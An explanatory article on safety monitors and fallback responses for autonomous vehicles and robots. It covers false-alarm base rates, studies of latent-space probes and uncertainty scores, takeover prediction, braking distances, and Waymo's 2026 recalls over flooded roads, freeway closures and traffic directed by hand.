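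A car's *operational design domain* is the set of conditions that its makers designed it for. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses traffic signs to illustrate the difference between situations inside and outside this domain. A Chinese sign lies outside the domain of a car developed for Europe, while a rare European sign lies inside it but may have too few examples in the training data. Even with adequate data, a network can fail to learn a sign because of how its developers trained it. A distance score has a good chance of flagging the Chinese sign but is unlikely to detect this last failure, because the image looks like the training data.

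Other monitors look for errors or danger directly. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) checks whether a driving model's path matches its written reasoning. If the reasoning calls for yielding to a cyclist but the path accelerates, at least one of them is wrong, even on an ordinary street. The check misses mistakes that the reasoning and path share. The paper also describes hazard monitors, which compare the planned path with the predicted movements of other road users. These monitors address danger most directly, but they depend on accurate predictions.

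### Why most warnings can be false

Dangerous situations are so rare that nearly all of even a good monitor's warnings can be false. At ten frames a second, an hour of driving contains 36,000 frames, so a false-positive rate of 1% means the monitor wrongly flags 360 frames an hour. Those frames could produce 360 separate warnings or a single warning lasting 36 seconds, so the rate per frame does not show how often the monitor would disturb a driver or passenger.

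Suppose a dangerous case occurs once in 100 hours, and a monitor catches 90% of such cases with one false alarm an hour. In 100 hours it will give 0.9 correct warnings on average and 100 false ones, so it is right in 0.9% of its warnings. In general, the share of correct warnings is

cd/(cd + f),

where c is the share of dangerous cases that the monitor catches, d is the number of cases per hour and f is the number of false alarms per hour. With c = 0.9 and d = 0.01:

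| False alarms | Share of warnings that are correct |
|---|---|
| 20 an hour | 0.04% |
| 1 an hour | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10 hours | 8% |
| 1 in 100 hours | 47% |
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 90% |

The false-alarm rate in the top row is close to Xu and Sankar's improved rate of 0.341 a minute. At one false alarm an hour, catching every dangerous case instead of 90% would raise the share of warnings that are correct only from 0.9% to 1.0%. Reducing false alarms helps much more, but for half of the warnings to be correct, the monitor could give only one false alarm about every 111 hours, or four million frames.

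Testing such a monitor takes a lot of driving. By Kalra and Paddock's calculation, engineers would need about 333 hours without a false alarm to claim with 95% confidence that false alarms occur no more than once every 111 hours. Measuring the share of dangerous cases the monitor catches takes longer, because collecting 30 cases would take about 3,000 hours.

The acceptable rate of false warnings depends on what each warning triggers. If a warning only marks a recording for engineers to review, it can be wrong 99 times in 100 and still save them work. A car that braked hard on every warning would be unusable at that error rate and could cause crashes.

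### Do a policy's internal features help?

Much recent work assumes that a policy's internal features reveal problems that its output does not. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested this assumption on recorded drives with two existing networks, LaneSegNet, which predicts nearby lanes from camera images, and VAD, which plans the car's path for the next three seconds. For each network, they trained one monitor on internal features and another on information available from outside the network. The outside information was the predicted lanes for LaneSegNet, and the planned path, the car's motion and the route command (such as "turn left") for VAD.

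The table gives each monitor's AUROC, where 0.5 means guessing.

| Information used | LaneSegNet: average lane error above 0.5 m | VAD: average path error above 2 m |
|---|---|---|
| Internal features | 0.780 | 0.868 |
| Inputs and outputs | 0.825 | 0.924 |
| Both | 0.811 | 0.917 |

Adding internal features to the outside information brought no statistically clear gain. For LaneSegNet, the 95% interval for the change ran from −0.035 to 0.008. The monitors were deliberately simple, so a more complex one might still benefit from the features.

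The VAD comparison favours the outside information, because the researchers define the error partly by the planned path. They therefore also predicted two outcomes that depend on information this monitor did not have. For plans that came within a metre of another road user, the AUROC was 0.703 with outside information and 0.705 with internal features. For plans that touched the edge of the road when the human driver's path did not, it was 0.818 and 0.780. Danger from other road users was much harder to predict than disagreement with the human driver, with either kind of information.

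Unusual inputs did not predict VAD's errors well. The researchers scored novelty with a mixture of Gaussians and used the score to predict path errors above 2 metres or collisions. The AUROC was 0.500 for features of the front-camera image and 0.526 for features of the overhead view, so neither did much better than guessing. Novelty predicted the errors of LaneSegNet, which detects lanes, better, with an AUROC of up to 0.729. One possible reason is that bad weather or an odd road layout makes lanes hard to see, while a planner can easily disagree with a human about when to speed up on an ordinary street. Three seconds ahead, 79.2% of VAD's plans were more than a metre too far forward or back, but only 31.5% were more than a metre off to the side.

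Monitors can also score highly by recognising the type of manoeuvre. When Advani and colleagues predicted whether the planned heading would be wrong by more than 10°, the route command alone scored 0.795, because such errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. Among strongly curved paths, all the monitors did little better than guessing. Such a monitor could warn at every turn without distinguishing which turns were planned badly.

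### A probe tested in closed loop

The audit by Advani and colleagues was an open-loop test. In *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe could predict failures within the next two seconds for policies driving in CARLA. They ran three policies on the 220 Bench2Drive routes and recorded collisions, red-light and stop-sign violations, and departures from the route. They used 132 routes to train the probe, 44 to choose its settings and 44 to test it.

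The probe reads the policy's internal features for each nearby road user, for the car itself and for each part of the map. It gives every item a risk score ℓᵢ and combines the N scores with

ρ = ln[(1/N) Σ exp(ℓᵢ)].

If nine items score 0 and one scores 5, this gives 2.8 rather than the ordinary average of 0.5, so one dangerous lorry still stands out in a crowded scene.

Liang and colleagues compared the probe with several monitors, including one based on changes in recent plans and controls. The last two columns give the share of failures that were preceded by a warning within two seconds, at thresholds that flag at most 5% of safe frames.

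| Policy | AUROC, probe | AUROC, plan consistency | Failures caught, probe | Failures caught, plan consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 0.833 | 0.715 | 49.7% | 50.5% |
| UniAD | 0.868 | 0.751 | 72.5% | 57.3% |
| VAD | 0.853 | 0.810 | 71.3% | 72.3% |

The probe separated frames better for all three policies but clearly caught more failures only with UniAD. These results can differ because one flagged frame is enough to catch a failure. With DriveTransformer, the probe flagged 30% of the frames that preceded failures and plan consistency flagged 14.5%, but the two methods caught about the same number of failures.

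For DriveTransformer, the probe gave an average of 0.70 seconds' warning before a failure and plan consistency gave 0.63 seconds, counting missed failures as zero. The probe caught about half the failures, so its average warning for those was about 1.4 seconds. A car at 54 km/h covers 21 metres in that time, which is enough to stop on dry asphalt (14 metres) but not on the wet, worn road (29 metres).

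A 5% limit on false positives still allows 1,800 wrongly flagged frames an hour at ten frames a second. The researchers also chose these thresholds on the test routes themselves, which a developer cannot do before release. In a separate test, they applied thresholds from the original routes to 220 new ones. The false-positive rate ranged from 2.7% to 6.4%, and the probe caught 69% to 72% of failures, so the probe transferred fairly well within CARLA.

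These results are compatible with the audit by Advani and colleagues. Liang and colleagues trained their probe on failures but compared it with risk scores calculated by fixed methods. They did not train a comparable monitor on the planned path and the car's motion, which was the strongest competitor in the audit. The probe also relied most on the features for the car itself. When it was retrained without them, the share of DriveTransformer's failures it caught fell from 49.7% to 31.0%. The car's speed and planned path may provide some of the same information.

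### Uncertainty across whole episodes

Marvi and colleagues developed their uncertainty score mainly for training. In *self-play*, copies of one policy control all the cars in a simulated scene. The researchers gave half the cars an extra reward for making their neighbours more uncertain, so that the others practised the situations they handled worst. The resulting policy reached its goal without a collision in 99.12% of nuPlan scenes it had not trained on, compared with 97.97% for ordinary self-play.

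Failures were more common when uncertainty was high in a test of about 113,000 episodes, each following one car through a simulated scene on a map from Waymo's data. A failure meant a collision, leaving the road or not finishing. The failure rate was 1.01% in the tenth of episodes with the lowest uncertainty and 14.96% in the tenth with the highest.

Uncertainty was strongly related to failure, but about 85% of even the most uncertain tenth of episodes contained no failure. The policy's overall failure rate was at most about 3.6%, so that tenth contained at least two-fifths of all failures, though many occurred in the other episodes. The researchers also converted uncertainty into a failure probability with a calibration error of 1.4 percentage points, which is not small compared with the overall failure rate.

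The comparison covers whole episodes, so it does not show whether uncertainty rose early enough for a warning. Uncertainty may well be high when a car is already sliding off the road. Dropout takes extra computing and can also make the policy worse. Adding it to ordinary self-play, without the extra reward, lowered the success rate on Waymo's maps from 99.29% to 98.50%.

### Predicting when a driver will take over

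Supervised driving on real roads provides a different kind of label, the moment when the driver takes control. For *BATON*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 204.9 hours of everyday driving from 173 people with comma.ai devices in their cars. Their benchmark uses 162.1 of those hours, with 1,793 takeovers. Before nearly all of these takeovers, openpilot was steering while the car's own cruise control managed the speed.

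The researchers trained models to predict a takeover within three seconds and tested them on drivers who were not in the training data. The best model caught 28% of takeovers with one false alarm an hour. But the models' inputs included the driver's use of the brake, accelerator and steering wheel, and a takeover usually begins with one of these, so the models were largely detecting takeovers that had already started. When the researchers removed these signals and used only data from at least a second before the driver acted, the best model caught two of 92 takeovers at the same false-alarm rate. Longer recordings and more complex models hardly helped.

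Takeovers are much more common than dangerous situations. The test drives included 217 takeovers in about 16 hours, so when a model caught 28% of them with one false alarm an hour, nearly 80% of its warnings were correct. If the event occurred only once in 100 hours, the same detection and false-alarm rates would make fewer than 0.3% of warnings correct.

Takeovers are also a poor measure of danger. Drivers take over to leave a motorway or because they are in a hurry, and an inattentive driver may not take over when the car is about to crash. The low score without driver inputs therefore shows that drivers' actions are hard to predict, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a monitor could detect a failing policy.

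openpilot already predicts its own disengagements, and Wang and colleagues could recover these predictions for five of the test drives. Its average precision, which averages the share of correct warnings over all thresholds, was 0.293, compared with 0.122 for guessing. A simple model trained on the car's signals reached 0.771 on the same data, but it had the driver's inputs and the researchers had trained it for exactly this task. Only three takeovers remained once the researchers excluded the driver's actions, too few to judge openpilot's predictor as an early warning.

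### Why these results cannot be ranked

The studies used different driving, predicted different events and counted success in different ways:

| Study | Driving | What the monitor predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advani and colleagues | Recorded on real roads, open loop | An average path error above 2 metres | AUROC 0.924 |
| Liang and colleagues | Simulated in CARLA, closed loop | A collision, violation or route departure within two seconds | AUROC 0.833 |
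| Marvi and colleagues | Simulated on maps of real roads, closed loop | A failure during an episode | Failure rates from 1.01% to 14.96% |
| Wang and colleagues | Recorded on real roads, with a supervising driver | A takeover within three seconds | 28% caught at one false alarm an hour |

The audit monitor's AUROC of 0.924 doesn't show that it is better than the probe in CARLA, because the two were tested on different cases and different kinds of failure. AUROC depends partly on how easy the safe cases are to recognise, so a test with many straight, empty roads raises any monitor's score. Both studies tested the policy VAD, and internal features gave an AUROC of 0.868 for its path errors on recordings and 0.853 for its failures in CARLA. These scores are similar, but a path error of 2 metres on an empty road is much less serious than a collision. In the audit, 31% of VAD's plans counted as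 failures under the broader definition that included collisions. Many of these failures must have been harmless, because VAD could hardly complete a journey if it made dangerous errors that often.

None of the four studies tested live warnings in a car on a real road. Advani and colleagues and Wang and colleagues analysed recordings, so their monitors could not affect the drive. A fair comparison would run several monitors on the same policy and the same drives, and measure how many dangerous events each one caught, how many false alarms it raised per hour and how many seconds of warning it gave. Hodge and colleagues recommend that developers set a measurable target before they build a monitor, such as a maximum false-positive rate at a given detection rate. For a car, the limit should be in false alarms per hour of driving rather than per frame.

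## What a vehicle can do after a warning, and what robotaxi recalls show

A warning is useful only if the vehicle still has time to act on it. Because most warnings may be false, the first response also has to be one the vehicle can make often without causing problems.

### Responses and the time they need

The mildest response is to slow down, which a car can do even when the cause of the warning is unknown. It can also widen its safety margins, for example by leaving a longer gap to the car ahead, or switch to a simpler controller whose behaviour engineers have verified. Such a controller might only keep the car in its lane and brake for any object in front. The car can also request advice from a remote operator, hand over to a driver if one is on board, or stop.

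Suppose a car is travelling at 108 km/h (30 m/s) on a freeway when cones that close its lane come into view. The distance it covers before stopping is

d = vt + v²/(2a),

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration. If detection and the brakes together take one second, the car covers 30 metres before it begins to slow. Full braking on dry asphalt, at about 7.8 m/s², takes another 57 metres, for a total of 87. On a wet and worn road with half the grip, the total is 145 metres. Braking at a gentle 2.5 m/s², which is easier on the passengers and on the drivers behind, takes 210 metres.

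The table gives rough times for the same car, including the one-second delay. The five seconds for a person to respond is an assumption, and the true time will vary with the person and situation.

| Response | Time needed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Slow to 72 km/h | 5 seconds with gentle braking | The car may still drive into the danger |
| Widen the gap to the car ahead from 2 to 3 seconds | 13 seconds, driving 7 km/h slower than that car | The measured distances have to be right |
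| Switch to a simpler controller | 1 second | A safe path has to exist at that moment |
| Ask a remote person | 5 seconds or more | Needs a connection and a free operator |
| Hand over to the driver | 5 seconds or more | The driver may not be watching the road |
| Stop | 5 seconds with full braking on a dry road, 13 with gentle braking | Traffic behind may hit the car |

The responses work better in combination, so a car that requests a human takeover should already be slowing down. If the car keeps its speed while it waits five seconds for a person to take over, it covers 150 metres before braking begins and stops after 207 metres in total. If it starts to brake gently after one second, it has slowed to 72 km/h when the person takes over and can stop within about 155 metres in total.

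A warning that comes too late for a full stop can still make a crash less severe. The probe tested in CARLA warned of the failures it caught about 1.4 seconds ahead on average. Full braking for that long on dry asphalt would slow this car only to about 68 km/h, but a crash into a stationary object would then involve 60% less energy than one without braking.

### When stopping is the dangerous choice

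A car that stops for no reason mostly causes annoyance on a quiet street, but on a freeway it becomes an obstacle. A driver approaching at 108 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs about 102 metres to stop on dry asphalt. If a lorry hides the stationary car and changes lane only when the driver is 80 metres from the car, the driver will hit it at about 67 km/h.

Pulling onto the shoulder avoids most of that danger, but the car may have to cross one or two lanes to get there, using the same perception that set off the warning. Some roads have no shoulder, and in roadworks people may be working on it. A stopped car can also block a fire engine. Waymo's system includes features meant to keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Because a response that is safe in one place can be dangerous in another, the car has to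 recognise what kind of place it is in before it can choose.

### Backups that share the fault

A backup controller adds little if it depends on the component that failed. Suppose a policy misses 100 of every 100,000 closed lanes, and a backup on its own would miss one in 100. If their failures are independent, both will miss only one closed lane in 100,000. But suppose 90 of the policy's 100 misses happen because its camera network does not recognise the cones. If the backup uses the same network, it will miss those 90 as well, so adding it will prevent only about 10 of the 100 misses.

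A separate radar or lidar system that brakes for solid objects would help with a stationary lorry. It might not keep the vehicle out of a closed lane, because the lane is often empty for a long way. For that, the backup would need independent information about the closure, such as a current list of planned roadworks.

### Stopping partway through a task

Engineers can also train the fallback into the policy. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated robot arms. A vision-language-action model is a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The researchers wanted the model to refuse one task, such as turning on a stove, and keep its other skills.

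Several existing methods seemed to work when the test began before the robot had moved. The researchers then let the original model start the task and switched to the retrained one partway through. Some retrained models that had never turned on the stove from the starting position now did so in every run. Others did not finish their task but dropped the bottle they were holding.

The remedy, SAFI, takes recordings of the forbidden task and replaces the action at every step with an instruction to keep the arm still and the gripper as it is. The model trains on these altered recordings together with unaltered recordings of the permitted tasks, so it learns what to do in the middle of a task. DAgger similarly teaches a driving policy to recover from positions an expert would not have reached.

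After a takeover, the original model completed the forbidden task in 99.7% of runs and had a physical incident, such as a dropped object, in 12.1%. With SAFI, these rates fell to 1.3% and zero. A model trained to return the arm to its home position did worse than SAFI, at 11.6% and 4.1%. SAFI kept most of the permitted skills, with success rates of 96.9% and 93.1% on two sets of tasks, compared with 99.2% and 94.2% for the original model. Without the recordings of permitted tasks, success on them fell to zero because the robot had learned to hold still all the time.

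A car can seldom just hold still. At 108 km/h, keeping the pedals and steering as they are means driving on, and braking to a halt can cause a crash. Liu and colleagues used the method only for tasks in which a scripted hold had first proved safe from the states where the takeover would occur. For driving, this check may be the most useful part of the work. Developers could start a planned stop at many points in a simulated drive, including halfway through a lane change or in the middle of a junction, and see which stops lead to a collision. The results would still depend on how well the simulator predicts the movement of traffic behind the car.

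### Walking without a camera

A legged robot has a fallback that cars lack. In *PROOF*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree Go2, a 15-kilogram four-legged robot, to climb platforms and jump gaps with the help of a depth camera. When the camera becomes unreliable, the robot ignores it and walks using only its sense of its own joints and movement.

Training had two stages, both in simulation. First, a teacher policy received an exact map of the ground, which the researchers removed at random so that the teacher also learned to walk without it. A student policy then learned to copy the teacher using depth images. The student estimates a code for the terrain and how uncertain that code is. A small network combines both with the robot's own motion to score whether the camera is usable. If the score falls below 0.5, the robot sets the terrain code to zero, and it uses the camera again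 only when the score reaches 0.8.

The researchers tested the policy with badly corrupted images on five kinds of simulated ground, with 100 runs on each. The table gives success rates.

| Policy | Rough flat ground | Uphill | Downhill | Up stairs | Down stairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100% | 99% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| No uncertainty estimate or switch | 96% | 79% | 84% | 73% | 91% |
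| Teacher never practised without the map | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Practising without the map made the largest difference, and a policy that had never learned to walk blind failed every time. Detecting the bad images and switching added about 14 percentage points on average. On the real robot, the researchers covered the lens, shone a torch into it and waved a mirror in front of it, among other disturbances. The remaining failures came from strong artificial motion blur on stairs, where the robot succeeded in three of five trials at 0.5 m/s and two of five at 1 m/s.

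The fallback covers only ordinary walking. A robot that cannot see a gap cannot prepare to jump it, so the researchers left gaps and platforms out of the test with corrupted images. They caution that the uncertainty is a relative signal, not a calibrated measure of error. It rose even with uncorrupted images while the robot was in the air over a gap, because the edge had moved out of view.

A car's wheel sensors can detect slipping, but not a cyclist or a closed lane. The training method does carry over, since developers could train a driving policy with its cameras, lidar or map missing, so that it has a tested way to slow down and pull over with whatever inputs remain. This would help with mud on a lens, but much less when every sensor works and the network misreads the scene. In that case, the camera-quality score of a system like this one might stay high.

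### Floods and roadworks

Waymo's 2026 recalls provide some evidence of how a deployed system responds to difficult situations on public roads. In the United States, a recall is a formal report of a safety defect and its remedy. For a robotaxi, the remedy is usually new software or a limit on where it drives. The manufacturer writes the report and NHTSA publishes it, so the descriptions below are largely Waymo's own.

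| Recall | Vehicles | Problem | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 3,791 | Driving into flooded lanes on faster roads | Limits based on weather and maps, pending a final remedy |
| June | 3,871 | Entering freeway construction zones | New software, better advance information and more remote assistance |
| November | 4,488 | Entering closed freeway lanes | Freeway driving suspended, remedy unfinished |
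| November | 4,488 | Mishandling traffic directed by hand | New software |

The flood recall began with an empty Waymo vehicle that came to a flooded stretch of 40 mph road on 20 April. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. The car had at least partly detected the hazard, but its response was too weak. A better detector would not have helped unless the car also treated its output as a reason to stop. Waymo responded the same day by restricting where and when its cars drove, to avoid a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. The company can apply this fallback before a trip starts, so it does not depend on the car's reaction in the last few seconds.

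NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 dated cases of Waymo cars driving into construction zones. In Phoenix, six cars drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned roadworks, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

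The report says the May entries happened because the system failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. A monitor for unfamiliar scenes might have helped with the recognition failure. It would have helped less if the car had recognised the cones but driven between them to avoid another hazard.

Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June, four days before the last vehicle got the update. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return in late July. The update improved the car's recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight against other hazards, and made the car slow down when it detects that it may be in one. That slowing depends on the same recognition that had failed. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned roadworks, which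 doesn't depend on the car recognizing a zone, and made more remote assistance possible after a car has entered one.

### The November recalls

The problem came back between 1 October and 6 November, when Waymo's cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents, as Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports from the recall documents. On 6 November, the company updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted by Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. On 9 November, three more cars entered coned-off freeway lanes.

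Those three entries show that the update did not solve the problem, though it may have reduced it. Eight incidents in five weeks and three in one day are too few to compare without knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove and how many closures they encountered. The longer sequence is stronger evidence, because every affected car had been running the June software for months when the autumn incidents began.

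California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on freeways on 11 November. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes two events behind the decision. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break on Interstate 280.

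In a traffic break, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back from a hazard ahead. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan says he was confused when he first saw this but slowed down anyway, because the officer clearly didn't want anyone to pass. No sign or lane marking tells drivers to do this. A Waymo car in a traffic break briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past, and an officer swerved in front of it.

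The recall for hand-directed traffic followed a collision. A Waymo car had been following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Reuters report. An officer's instruction to wait still applies when a passing bus hides the officer, so a system has to keep track of officers it can no longer detect. Waymo finished that update on 6 November too, and filed both recalls on 19 November.

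By then the company had stopped all freeway service in the United States. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the five areas affected: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Freeway service was still suspended on 30 November, when Rivers described the closed-lane remedy as unfinished. Street service continues, and Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. The DMV has set no date for lifting its ban and first wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

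Roadworks, floods and police directing traffic are familiar parts of driving, yet one of the most widely used driverless systems failed to handle them. School buses may be another example. Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 because its cars could stop for a school bus and then set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing. NHTSA is now investigating whether the recall fix failed, and Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo had installed it.

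The May and June recall reports do not mention simulation, so they don't show whether it contributed to the failures. Waymo runs each revised version of its software through its simulator before release. The simulator may have lacked closures like these or made them too easy to recognise, or it may have reproduced the failures and the company may have judged them rare enough to accept. Neither report has an entry under the cause of the defect or under any warning that can occur. They therefore don't show whether an onboard monitor raised an alarm that the car ignored, or whether there was no alarm.

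### Waymo's reply and its crash record

Waymo calls the recalls voluntary and "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach" in a statement that Wilkins quotes. The company reports no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane events and called the freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents", as Potter reports. The DMV disagrees, calling the entries into construction zones recurrent.

Waymo also claims that, over the miles its cars have driven without a human at the wheel, they have had 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries. These are the company's own comparisons, and they depend on how well the human figures match the roads and conditions in which the cars operate. But the reductions are large, and nothing in the recalls contradicts them.

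A car can drive very well on average and still do badly in one kind of situation, just as a 90% error bound can hold overall and fail on every wet road. Closed freeway lanes probably make up a tiny share of Waymo's miles. The Waymo cars that entered them did not collide with anything, so crash figures don't include those entries, even though road workers rely on traffic staying out of closed lanes.
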